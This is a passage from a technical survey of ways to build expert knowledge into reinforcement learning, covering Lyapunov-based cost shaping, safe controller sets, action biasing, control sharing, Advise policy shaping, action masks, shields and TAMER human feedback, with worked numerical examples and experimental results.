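### A cost that favours stability

An engineer who wants the Lyapunov function to stabilise the trained system has to let it change the optimum. Westenbroek and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a control Lyapunov function W from model-based control. They follow the engineering convention of minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, and add this term to the cost of each step:

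W(s′) − W(s)

The term contains no discount factor. In the corridor, the same omission led the agent to linger short of the goal. Adding up the discounted terms along a path shows why the effect is different here:

−W(s₀) + (1 − γ)[W(s₁) + γW(s₂) + γ²W(s₃) + …]

The first part is fixed by the starting state. The rest is a penalty of (1 − γ)W for every later state, which is zero only at the target. The corridor potential was positive everywhere before the goal, so its leftover term rewarded the agent for waiting, whereas this one penalizes the agent for being away from the target. The penalty vanishes at γ = 1, the only setting at which the shaping term is guaranteed to leave the original optimum unchanged.

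The added term W(s′) − W(s) also explains why a smaller discount factor is enough. Suppose W(s) = s² and an agent at s = 1 incurs a cost of 0.1s² per step for its position and 0.5 for each move. Moving to the target at s = 0 costs 0.6 in total, while staying costs 0.1 / (1 − γ). Without the added term, the agent moves only if γ is above 0.83, because a lower γ gives too little weight to later costs. With the term, moving has an immediate cost of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, against 0.1 for staying, so the agent moves even at γ = 0, when it considers only the current step.

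A learner with a small discount factor has less of the future to estimate and usually needs less data. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that their cost functions lead to stabilising controllers at smaller discount factors. They also show that a policy can be far from optimal for the new cost function and still stabilise the system, which is useful when training has to stop early.

They tested the method on two physical machines, a cart balancing a pole and the A1, a four-legged robot. Fine-tuning took seconds of data on the cart and a few minutes on the A1. In simulation, learning a stabilising policy took orders of magnitude less data with the new costs than with standard ones. An energy function from an approximate model was good enough for these results. A badly wrong model is a greater risk when the discount factor is small, because the less the agent looks ahead, the more it relies on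 W to choose its actions.

### Queues that can grow without limit

Both calculations so far assume that the energy stays bounded, or at least grows slowly enough for discounting to remove it. In some systems, the energy has no natural limit. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2024) studies a server that must choose at each step which of two queues to serve. Jobs arrive at random and service sometimes fails. The aim is to minimize the average number of jobs waiting over an endless run with no resets. A policy is stable if this average is finite.

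They add ℓ(s′) − ℓ(s) to the cost, where ℓ is a Lyapunov function such as the sum of the squared queue lengths. Over T steps the differences telescope to the final energy minus the initial energy. The shaped average cost of a policy is therefore

J_shaped = J + lim E[ℓ(s at time T + 1)] / T.

Shaping keeps the original optimum if the expected energy stays bounded over time under every optimal policy. The last term is then zero for those policies. For all others it is zero or positive, because ℓ is never negative. Shaping can therefore make a bad policy look worse, but not better than the best one. Pavse and colleagues point out that the original shaping theorem would require a bounded shaping term in such a setting, which rules out Lyapunov functions. Their condition on expected energy holds for many queueing problems, as long as very long queues are rare enough under good policies.

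A policy that minimises the average queue length is automatically stable, so in principle the agent should not need this help. In practice, the average-cost version of PPO failed to find a stable policy in any of six queueing environments. Randomness hides the consequences of single actions. Queue lengths may stay the same when the server wastes its turn on an empty queue, and a new job may arrive as soon as it serves the right one. Before any training, Pavse and colleagues measured the learner's estimate of how much worse than average it was to serve an empty queue while jobs waited in the other. On a normalised scale, the estimate was 0.09 with the plain cost and 0.25 with either a linear or a quadratic Lyapunov term. In one two-queue system, the plain learner chose to serve an empty queue about 40 per cent of the time, whereas the shaped learner soon stopped doing so.

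The full method, STOP, also compresses large queue lengths before they enter the neural network. It matched or beat MaxWeight, a strong scheduling rule that uses partial knowledge of the system's dynamics, in four of the six environments. In the most heavily loaded environment, every method was unstable. Neither the compression nor the Lyapunov term was sufficient alone in the harder tests, so the results are not due to shaping alone.

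The choice of function mattered greatly. Pavse and colleagues raised the queue lengths to seven different powers between 1 and 5. The cubic version did reasonably well in every environment, while the lowest and highest powers worked in only two or three. They had expected any function that satisfies the control Lyapunov conditions to help, but report that this was often false. Their explanation is that raising the power brings ℓ closer to the true long-run cost, until the values for long queues become so large and noisy that they disrupt learning.

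### Letting the agent choose only among safe controllers

Perkins and Barto apply the same kind of knowledge to the available actions by letting the agent switch only among ready-made controllers. Each controller runs for a second at a time and lowers a Lyapunov function L.

Their main guarantee is that if every available action, from every state outside the target set, either takes the agent into the set or lowers L by at least Δ, then an agent starting in state s enters the set within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. This follows because L is positive everywhere outside the set. With L(s) = 2 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 20 steps. The guarantee holds however the agent chooses among the available actions. A weaker version covers noisy systems. If L has an upper limit and there is always some minimum chance that it falls by a sufficient amount, the agent reaches the target with probability 1, but there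 is no fixed limit on the number of steps.

The first test was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With length, mass and gravity all set to 1, the pendulum's mechanical energy is 1 + cos θ + ½ω², where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. A pendulum hanging at rest has energy 0. Once the energy reaches exactly 2, the pendulum swings up and comes to rest upright with no torque. Perkins and Barto therefore used the shortfall, L = 2 − energy, as their Lyapunov function. Energy changes at the rate ω × torque, so a controller that pushes in the direction of motion always reduces L.

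They compared four agents that used progressively less of this knowledge, each in 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials. The early figures below come from the first ten test trials of each run and the final ones from the last thousand. A trial ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

| What the agent could use | Early trials reaching the goal | Early mean time | Final mean time |
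|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising controllers only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Energy-raising controllers and constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torques, with energy 2 as the goal | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller, without the energy goal | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

Only the restricted agent reached the goal in every trial, and its longest test trial took 35.2 seconds. The second agent had the same safe controllers plus two constant torques, and some of its test trials timed out. It could end up repeatedly applying one constant torque, which keeps the pendulum in a cycle that never reaches the required energy. Its learning trials all succeeded because random exploratory actions broke such cycles. The guarantee therefore depended on restricting the agent to the safe controllers, not just including them among its choices.

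The restricted agent ended up the slowest, taking 21.0 seconds against 18.7, about 12 per cent longer. A pendulum gains little energy when it is barely moving, so pushing against the motion near each turning point saves time by turning it round sooner. The restricted agent could not do this, because it briefly lowers the energy. Shaping with the same function would have discouraged the manoeuvre at first but left the agent free to discover it, though without the guarantee. The restricted agent was still faster than its designers' best simple strategy, which took 24.8 seconds.

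The restriction does not always reduce performance. In a second task, random disturbances kept knocking the pendulum down, and the agent had to hold it near upright for as much of 999 seconds as possible. In its first test trial, the agent with Lyapunov-designed controllers left it down for 468 seconds, compared with 922 for the agent with plain torques. By the last hundred trials, the times were 193 and 203 seconds.

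Perkins and Barto found that an agent controlling a simulated three-joint robot arm needed this knowledge to learn at all, because reaching the goal with simple constant-torque actions was virtually impossible. They gave the agent controllers from standard robotics instead. They made each one safe by having a trusted controller take over whenever the chosen one would not lower the energy fast enough, which is much how a shield works.

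### What the expert has to supply

Lyapunov-based shaping needs a target state and an energy function. Limiting the agent's actions also requires enough knowledge of the dynamics to tell which actions lower that function. In practice, shaping requires some of this knowledge too, because an obvious distance measure is often not a Lyapunov function. For example, if a cart is one metre to the right of its target and moving right at one metre per step, and its motor affects its speed only from the next step, the cart will be two metres away after this step whatever the agent does. No action lowers the squared distance, so a useful function has to include the speed. Similarly, the weak pendulum's angle from upright must grow on every backswing of a successful run, even while its energy keeps rising.

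Standard methods help find a Lyapunov function near the target. For a pole on a cart, Kushwaha and Biron suggest a quadratic function of position, angle and both speeds. An engineer obtains its coefficients by approximating the motion near upright with linear equations and solving for the best controller of the approximate system. The approximation gets worse further from the target.

The pendulum controllers show that an expert rule can take a lot of work even when the physics is simple. An obvious way to raise the pendulum's energy is to always push at full torque in the direction of motion, but Perkins and Barto found that the pendulum may almost stop where the torque exactly balances gravity. They halved the torque around those points and then proved that every second of control adds at least a fixed amount of energy. The result depends on the equations of motion, and they acknowledge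 that an engineer still has to worry about whether the real machine behaves enough like the model.

Many safety rules specify states to avoid instead of a target to reach, as a Lyapunov function does, and engineers express these rules with barrier functions. In Kushwaha and Biron's convention, a barrier function h is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. For a cart that must stay within a distance p_max of the centre of its track, h = p² − p_max², where p is the cart's position measured from the centre. The condition h(s′) ≤ (1 − η)h(s), with η between 0 and 1, keeps a system that starts safe within the safe set, and a smaller η makes it approach the edge more cautiously. A program can enforce both Lyapunov and barrier conditions by replacing the learner's action with the nearest one that satisfies them. The two conditions may conflict, for instance when the way to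 the target crosses the forbidden region, so programs often relax the Lyapunov condition by a penalised amount to ensure that some action is always available.

### Soft safety and learned certificates

Kushwaha and Biron sort the Lyapunov literature by where the Lyapunov function enters the learning process. They classify safety under reward shaping as soft. A penalty only discourages violations of the stability condition, so the agent may still violate it during or after training. They also find that performance is sensitive to the shaping weight and to assumptions about discounting, and warn that shaping can distort the optimum.

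The warning about the optimum applies to terms that depart from the potential-based form, as Westenbroek and colleagues deliberately do in their cost function. Terms that keep the exact form are still sensitive to the weight. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping with λ = 100 and V(s) = s² amounts to initializing a Q-learner's value estimates at s = 2 to −400. If the task gives a reward of 1 for success, the learner needs many updates to correct those estimates.

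Several research groups try to spare the expert the work by training a neural network to represent the Lyapunov function. In the method of Chang and colleagues (2021), as Kushwaha and Biron describe it, the training loss penalises violations of each condition: negative values of V, any rise in V along the system's path and any nonzero value at the target. Without a model of the system, the program estimates the rate of change of V as [V(s′) − V(s)] / Δt, where Δt is the time between steps. Dividing by a small Δt magnifies errors, so if Δt is 0.01 seconds, an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 1 in the rate.

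A loss of zero shows only that the sampled states satisfy the Lyapunov condition. Lyapunov's theorem requires the condition to hold throughout a region, but the samples come from the states that the current policy visits. Kushwaha and Biron warn that a learned function can therefore look valid along the agent's usual paths and fail as soon as the policy or the environment takes the agent elsewhere. They list this as an open problem and call for explicit tests of how well such functions generalise.

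Some methods do certify a whole region. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) learn a statistical model of the system with error bounds, require the Lyapunov function to fall even in the worst case those bounds allow, and enlarge the safe region as they collect more data. The bounds make the agent cautious, and the statistical models are hard to scale to systems with many variables. An expert must also still supply a controller known to be safe before learning can begin.

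## Letting a rule choose or restrict the action

Perkins and Barto's pendulum learner could choose only among controllers that raised its energy. Most action guidance is less strict. For a learner with a table of action values, every form of it fits into the same training loop:

```
repeat for each episode:
    observe the starting state s
    until the episode ends:
        a = choose(s)                        (the rule acts here)
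        take action a; observe r and s'
        Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]
        s = s'
    β = 0.98 × β                             (if the influence fades)
```

The methods differ mainly in the function `choose`.

### Adding a score when choosing

Action biasing is the gentlest form. The rule gives every action a score H(s, a), and the agent adds a weighted version of it to its own values when it chooses:

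```
choose(s), action biasing:
    with probability ε, return a random action
    otherwise return the action with the highest Q(s,a) + β·H(s,a)
```

The agent then updates Q for the action it took, without adding the score to the table. Knox and Stone note that an older algorithm, heuristically accelerated Q-learning, selects actions this way. In *Heuristically accelerated Q-learning*, Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2004) gave Q-learning a heuristic function that influences the choice of action, to speed up learning.

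The score changes the agent's choice only when the actions' values are close. Suppose a mistaken rule gives left a score of 1 and right a score of 0 in the six-cell corridor, where γ is 0.9, and the agent has already learned the correct values. In cell 4, right is worth 0.19 more than left, so the agent follows the rule only while β is above 0.19. In cell 0, the difference is 0.066. If β starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, the agent stops following the rule in cell 4 after 83 episodes and in cell 0 after 135. At the start of training, when every value is zero, even a tiny β is enough to make the agent follow the rule.

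The same arithmetic limits the harm from a bonus that never fades. The chosen action's estimated value can fall short of the best action's by at most β times the range of H. In Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments, the trainer model's outputs typically lay between −2 and 2, a range of 4, so with β = 0.01 the shortfall is at most 0.04, too small to change any choice in the corridor once the values are correct. The right β depends on the size of the rewards, so a designer who multiplies every reward by 100 must also multiply β by 100 to keep the same effect.

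Q-learning is exploration insensitive, so the random actions in `choose` are enough to protect its table from a bad score. *Heuristically accelerated reinforcement learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2012) proved convergence for the whole class of heuristically accelerated algorithms and an upper limit on the error in the value estimates. It also extended the method to SARSA(λ) and two other algorithms that spread each update over recently visited states.

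### Handing over some of the steps

Control sharing gives the rule complete control of some steps and none of the others:

```
choose(s), control sharing:
    with probability min(β, 1), return the rule's preferred action
    otherwise return the learner's own choice
```

The method uses only the rule's preferred action, so the size of the rule's scores doesn't matter. But it also takes no account of what the agent has learned, so an agent that has discovered that the rule's action is bad in some state will still take it there with probability β.

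On Knox and Stone's schedule, β, the probability that the rule picks the action, is 0.98ⁿ after n episodes, so it halves about every 34 episodes (ln 0.5 / ln 0.98). After 500 episodes, the rule picks about one action in 24,000. Over the whole run, the probabilities add up to 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50, so the rule controls the equivalent of 50 episodes, most of them early.

Even a small β can matter in long episodes. If the rule picks 1 per cent of actions, it picks at least one action in 63 per cent of 100-step episodes. A decay factor that suits one run may be too slow for a shorter one. If β starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, the rule still chooses about 5 per cent of actions at the end of a 150-episode run. Starting β above 1 delays the point at which the agent begins to choose actions. With an initial β of 2, the rule chooses every action for roughly the first 34 episodes.

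Knox and Stone trace control sharing to π-reuse, in which the guide is a policy the agent learned for an earlier task. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) tested it on a simulated robot in a building of 24 by 21 cells, where each task had a different goal. The old policy's probability of choosing the action started at 1 in every episode and shrank by 5 per cent at each step. The probability falls to about half after 14 steps, and the old policy makes about 20 of the choices in a 100-step episode, on average. It can take the robot across the building and leave the agent to learn the end of the route.

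This worked when the two goals were close. Fernández and Veloso measured the average discounted reward per episode since the start of training. With a policy whose goal was in the same room as the new goal, the average passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled around 0.2 after 400. A learner that started from scratch and always took its highest-valued action only got close to 0.1. With policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, worse than starting from scratch.

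Fernández and Veloso designed their full algorithm, PRQ-learning, to pick the right policy without an expert. It keeps a library of old policies, and for each episode it chooses either one of these or the new policy alone, favouring those that have earned the most reward so far. In the building, 25 episodes were enough to show which old policy was most useful.

### Learning from someone else's actions

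When a guide acts, the program should record the action that the agent executed. Suppose the learner proposes left in cell 4 of the corridor, but the rule overrides it with right and the agent reaches the goal. If the program credits the reward to left, repeated overrides raise Q(4, left) from its correct value of 0.81 to 1, the same as the value of right. The error does no damage while the rule chooses the action, but the agent may turn back in cell 4 once the rule fades.

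Recording the right action is enough for an off-policy learner, which can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Fernández and Veloso require an off-policy learner because their schedule returns control to the old policy at the start of every episode.

SARSA is on-policy, since a′ in its update is the action the agent takes next:

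Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the agent moves from cell 3 to cell 4, where right is worth 1 and left 0.81, and a mistaken guide then moves it left. Q-learning adjusts Q(3, right) towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and SARSA adjusts it towards 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73. SARSA's lower target is correct for an agent with a bad guide. As β falls, SARSA's estimates come to reflect the learner's own behaviour, provided it keeps exploring and updating for long enough afterwards. Annealing β therefore affects an on-policy learner's values as well as its choice of actions.

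Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust action probabilities directly, and their standard update assumes that the agent drew each action from the policy under training. An action supplied by a guide breaks that assumption. Knox and Stone restricted their 2010 analysis to learners that use action values, so their results do not show that control sharing works with PPO.

### Feedback as evidence about the best action

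Action biasing and control sharing both need a value of β and usually a schedule for it. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) replaced β and its schedule with an estimate of how reliable the trainer is. Its algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" from the trainer as evidence about which action is best. It assumes that every state has exactly one best action, that the trainer knows which one it is, and that each comment is correct with probability C.

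Let Δ(s, a) be the number of "right" comments on action a in state s minus the number of "wrong" ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a is the best action, given the feedback alone, is proportional to

C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j).

Suppose C is 0.8 and there are two actions, *left* and *right*. The trainer has called *right* correct three times and incorrect once, and has not commented on *left*. Then Δ is 2 for *right* and 0 for *left*. The formula gives 0.8² = 0.64 for *right* and 0.2² = 0.04 for *left*, or odds of 16 to 1 in favor of *right*.

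The learner must also express its own experience as probabilities. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a distribution over each action value. The program samples from these distributions many times and estimates the probability that an action is best from how often it has the highest sampled value. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the feedback and rescales the results to add up to 1. If experience gives right a probability of 0.3, the feedback raises it to 0.87. If experience gives it 0.001, the same feedback raises it only to about 0.016. The trainer's influence therefore fades without a schedule as the learner becomes more certain. The feedback has no effect when C = 0.5, because the comments are then no better than coin flips.

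Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the human trainer. The figures below give the gain in cumulative reward over the unaided learner across 300 episodes, as a share of the maximum possible reward. "Perfect" feedback follows every action and is always right. "Moderate" feedback follows half the actions and is right 80 per cent of the time.

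| Method | Pac-Man, perfect | Frogger, perfect | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise was clearly best with perfect feedback, but action biasing did better in Pac-Man with moderate feedback. The test favoured Advise somewhat. Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C in each condition, but tuned the other methods on perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. Where a state had several equally good actions, they also changed the task reward to penalise all but one, because the formula assumes a single best action.

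However, the fixed settings exposed a practical weakness of β. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, action biasing and control sharing had almost no effect with the settings that had worked on the small board, while Advise did about as well as before. An expert who uses Advise still has to estimate C. An estimate of 0.55 for a trainer who was right 80 per cent of the time wasted nearly all the feedback, and too high an estimate can worsen the final policy when feedback is rare.

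### Making actions unlikely or impossible

Masks also change the probabilities of actions. A policy network produces a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(score) for each action by the sum over all actions. A mask changes the scores before this step:

```
choose(s), soft or hard mask:
    l = the network's logits for all actions in s
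    for each action a that the rule advises against:
        soft mask:  l[a] = l[a] − c
        hard mask:  l[a] = −100,000,000
    return an action drawn from softmax(l)
```

With four equal logits, each action has a probability of 25 per cent. A soft mask with c = 2 on one action lowers its probability to about 4 per cent. The network can cancel the penalty by raising that logit by 2, so in principle a soft mask rules out no policy. But the agent must try the action often enough to find out that it is good. With c = 10, the agent would initially try it about once in 66,000 choices, so the mask is hard for most practical purposes.

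This freedom lowers performance when the rule is right. In Syed's key-and-door task with complete and correct facts, the soft mask reached a solve rate of 0.89 and an area under the learning curve of 0.52, compared with 1.00 and 0.77 for the hard mask. The soft mask did better when some of the facts were missing.

Syed's hard mask turns a rule about objects into a rule about actions. It blocks "pick up" if the facts cover which objects the agent can pick up but do not list the one in front of it. It treats "toggle", which opens doors, the same way. If the facts do not cover which objects an action works on, the mask permits the action. In random play with complete facts, the mask removed an average of 26 per cent of the available actions and blocked none of the 2,595 opportunities to pick up the key or open the door.

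A policy-gradient learner must use the masked probabilities in its update as well as in its choice. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, illustrate this with four actions, all with a logit of 1, of which the third is invalid. Suppose the agent takes the first action and receives a return of 1. The two versions of the update push the logits in these directions:

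| Update uses | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked probabilities | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Masked probabilities | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón proved that the gradient computed with the mask applied is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, which is all the policy gradient theorem requires of them. The proof covers any mask that depends only on the state, including the heuristics in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, which uses the same calculation. But it guarantees only that the learner improves among the permitted actions. The agent can still reach the original optimum only if the mask leaves at least one best action available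 in every state the agent may visit.

Some programs apply the mask when choosing an action but not when updating the policy. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) calls this naive masking, because the policy that acts differs from the one used to compute the update. Huang and Ontañón measured the effect in a small strategy game in which the agent had to pick a unit and send it to harvest resources. On the largest map, with 576 cells, a random choice of unit was valid only 0.34 per cent of the time. The agent solved the task after 18 per cent of the training time with correct masking and after 49 per cent with naive masking. The policy also changed much more between updates under naive masking. The agent with naive masking still solved the task on all four map sizes, and on the smallest it found extra resources that the other agents missed. These results, from only four runs per condition, suggest that naive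 masking is slow and erratic, but they don't show that it fails.

Huang and Ontañón also tried penalizing invalid actions instead of masking them, which failed on every map except the smallest. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes one way that learning without a mask can go wrong. A network uses the same internal features in many states, so when it learns to avoid an action where that action is invalid, it also makes the action less likely in states it has not yet visited. For example, an agent that has learned not to try opening doors in empty corridors may be less likely to open a door when it reaches one. A mask prevents this because it sends no gradient to the invalid action. For the same reason, the network does not learn to avoid invalid actions on its own, and performance can drop when the mask is removed.

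In Q-learning, the maximum in the update must also include only permitted actions. Suppose every entry in the corridor table starts at 1 and a mask forbids stepping left. The entries for left never change, so a maximum over both actions always returns 1, and Q(0, right) settles at 0.9 instead of its true value of 0.66.

### Computing a shield from a model

The designer of a mask usually specifies the allowed actions directly, whereas a shield's allowed actions are computed from a model of the environment and a safety condition. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a shielding toolkit for small grid worlds. Its first part, TempestPy, computes shields and connects them to standard training programs. The second, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery floors and hostile agents to the MiniGrid environments and automatically generates a model of each environment.

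The user states the condition as a query, such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which asks for the lowest achievable probability of entering an unsafe state within 15 steps. For each state and action, the program then computes a risk:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. The program does this calculation once, before training, and stores the results.

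Consider a floor that slopes towards lava. Every move has a 10 per cent chance of sliding the agent one cell towards the lava instead of where it meant to go. With a horizon of two steps, the risks are:

| Move | From the cell next to the lava | From one cell further away |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the lava | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Along the edge | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Towards the lava | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The 0.19 combines a 0.1 chance of sliding in immediately with a 0.9 chance of facing the same danger again on the next step. The user sets a threshold δ, and the shield treats any action with a higher risk as unsafe. With δ = 0.05, an agent one cell further from the lava may move along the edge or away from it, but not towards it. Next to the lava, no action meets the threshold, so the shield allows only the least risky one, moving away.

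A shield can act before or after the learner chooses:

```
choose(s), pre-shield:
    allowed = all actions with risk(s,a) ≤ δ
    if allowed is empty, allowed = the actions with the lowest risk
    return the learner's choice from allowed

choose(s), post-shield:
    a = the learner's choice from all actions
    if risk(s,a) > δ, a = fallback(s,a)
    return a
```

The pre-shield is a hard mask with computed entries, so the learner updates as it would under any other mask. The post-shield works with any learning algorithm. The user supplies the fallback that replaces an unsafe action, such as braking or the safe action with the highest learned value. Pranger and Könighofer warn that these corrections may bias the learning signal. A Q-learner can avoid the bias by recording the executed action. A policy-gradient learner can record its proposed action and treat the shield as part of the environment,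 but it then learns the results of proposing actions with the shield in place. It may therefore keep proposing dangerous actions, so the shield can't be removed.

The threshold limits the risk of each decision, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but it does not cap the risk of a whole episode. On the sloping floor, an agent that keeps moving along the second row takes a risk of about 1 per cent with each move, and after 100 moves it has a 63 per cent chance of having fallen in. With δ = 0 and an unlimited horizon, an agent that starts in a state with a risk-free action stays safe for ever if the model is right. A short horizon weakens this guarantee, because an action can be free of risk for the next 15 steps and still make disaster unavoidable later.

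Pranger and Könighofer trained PPO with pre-shields in two environments, with five runs per condition. On a slippery path beside lava, agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. In the other environment, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shield there used a threshold of zero and was computed for an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided capture, while the unshielded one never learned to evade the opponent reliably.

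In these experiments, the toolkit generated the model from the environment, so the two were guaranteed to match. In other settings, an expert has to write the model in a specialised language called PRISM, decide which details matter for safety, and supply a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The program also has to list every state, which for now limits the method to small state spaces.

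## Reward shaping and control sharing compared in the TAMER experiments

Knox and Stone used the same model of a trainer's approval to guide a reinforcement learner in several ways, so their experiments compare reward shaping and control sharing directly. The model comes from TAMER, which they first designed for agents that have no task reward.

### From button presses to a model of approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out how TAMER turns a trainer's key presses into behaviour. While the trainer watches the agent on a screen, the program runs this loop:

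```
repeat at every time step:
    h = feedback from the keys since the last step
    if h is not 0:
        c[t] = probability that h refers to recent step t
        x = sum over recent steps of c[t] × features(s[t], a[t])
        w = w + α × (h − w·x) × x
    observe the state s
    a = the action with the highest w·features(s, a)
    take action a
```

The features are numbers that describe a state and an action, and Ĥ(s, a) is their weighted sum, w·features(s, a). If the model predicts 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it, as in ordinary regression. When the trainer presses nothing, the program doesn't change the weights, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

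The program must match each press to the right action. A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can judge every placement. In mountain car, a standard test task, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each action. The program therefore spreads the credit for a press over recent steps. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that trainers respond after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. A press that arrives just as a step ends gives that step no credit, the step before it 25 per cent, and each of the two steps before that 37.5 per cent.

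The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted approval and never explores at random. Knox and Stone found that this was enough in both tasks. A trainer who dislikes an action keeps disapproving until its predicted approval falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

Nine people trained Tetris agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. SARSA(λ), the learner in the later experiments, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games, but methods that search directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Nineteen people trained mountain car agents, which beat a well-tuned SARSA(λ) agent for about five episodes before it caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did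 at least as well as the other fifteen. These results led Knox and Stone to combine human approval with the task reward, because agents learn quickly from approval but can eventually reach a better policy by learning from the task reward.

### Approval as a value or as a reward

Knox and Stone argue that a program should not treat a trainer's approval as a reward, even though both are numbers received after an action. A reward describes one step, and the learner has to work out the later consequences. A trainer who approves of an action has usually considered those consequences already. In their 2012 paper, they describe approval as more similar to an action value, though a noisy and slightly delayed one.

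The difference matters when the program adds up feedback. Suppose a trainer in the six-cell corridor gives 1 for every step right and −0.5 for every step left, and γ is 0.99. If these numbers are rewards, an agent that moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever collects a discounted total of about 25, while one that walks to the goal collects about 5.9, including the task reward. If they are action values, the agent compares 1 with −0.5 and goes right. According to Najar and Chetouani, Dorigo and Colombetti treated feedback this way in 1994 by setting the discount factor to zero, and Knox and Stone later compared several discount factors for Ĥ and found zero the most suitable.

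Other researchers have questioned this reading. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) points out that TAMER takes feedback to depend only on the action, whatever the agent usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback is better modelled as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

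Here Q and V are the values of the action and the state under the agent's current policy. The advantage is positive for an action that improves on the agent's usual behaviour, and it shrinks to zero as the agent adopts that action. This fits a trainer who praises a new skill and stops once the agent has learned it. Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the policy directly from the feedback.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) tested algorithms on feedback with a different meaning from the one they were designed for. In a 10 × 10 grid, a variant of COACH and ordinary Q-learning both did well whether the feedback represented a reward, a preferred policy or an advantage. TAMER had trouble with rewards and advantages, although MacGlashan and colleagues had found that it could handle advantages.

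Whether it is safe to add feedback to the reward also depends on how the feedback is interpreted. For a fixed policy, the advantage equals, on average, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the task reward plus a potential-based term with Φ = V. If feedback were exactly the advantage of a fixed policy, a program could add it to the reward without changing which policies are best. Adding an action value could change them. Real feedback may be neither an advantage nor an action value, because people also use it for other purposes. Najar and Chetouani cite experiments in which trainers pressed the feedback buttons to suggest future actions, and in which performance improved once trainers had a separate channel for guidance.

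### Eight ways to combine approval with reward

In 2010, Knox and Stone trained Ĥ, froze it, and then combined it with SARSA(λ) in eight ways. The task was mountain car, in which a car starts in a valley and has to swing back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one of them. The agent observes the car's position and velocity, can accelerate either way or not at all, and receives −1 for each step until it reaches the goal.

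The experiments used two models from the 19 trainers' sessions: one from near the middle of the ranking, to represent a typical trainer, and the best one. Each method had at least 30 runs of 500 episodes with each model. In the table, w is a weight that shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, and c is a constant. The results compare total reward over the run with that of SARSA(λ) at its best. They are for learners with pessimistic starting values, which suited most methods better.

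| Method | How it uses Ĥ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Learn from R(s, a) + w·Ĥ(s, a) | Better |
| 2. Extra feature | Add Ĥ(s, a) to the inputs from which the learner estimates Q | Worse |
| 3. Starting values | Train Q to match c·Ĥ(s, a) before learning | Not consistently better |
| 4. Q augmentation | Use Q(s, a) + c·Ĥ(s, a) for both choices and updates | Better |
| 5. Extra action | Add the option "do what Ĥ prefers" | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
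| 6. Action biasing | Choose by Q(s, a) + w·Ĥ(s, a) | Best |
| 7. Control sharing | Follow Ĥ with a probability that starts at 1 and fades like w | Second best |
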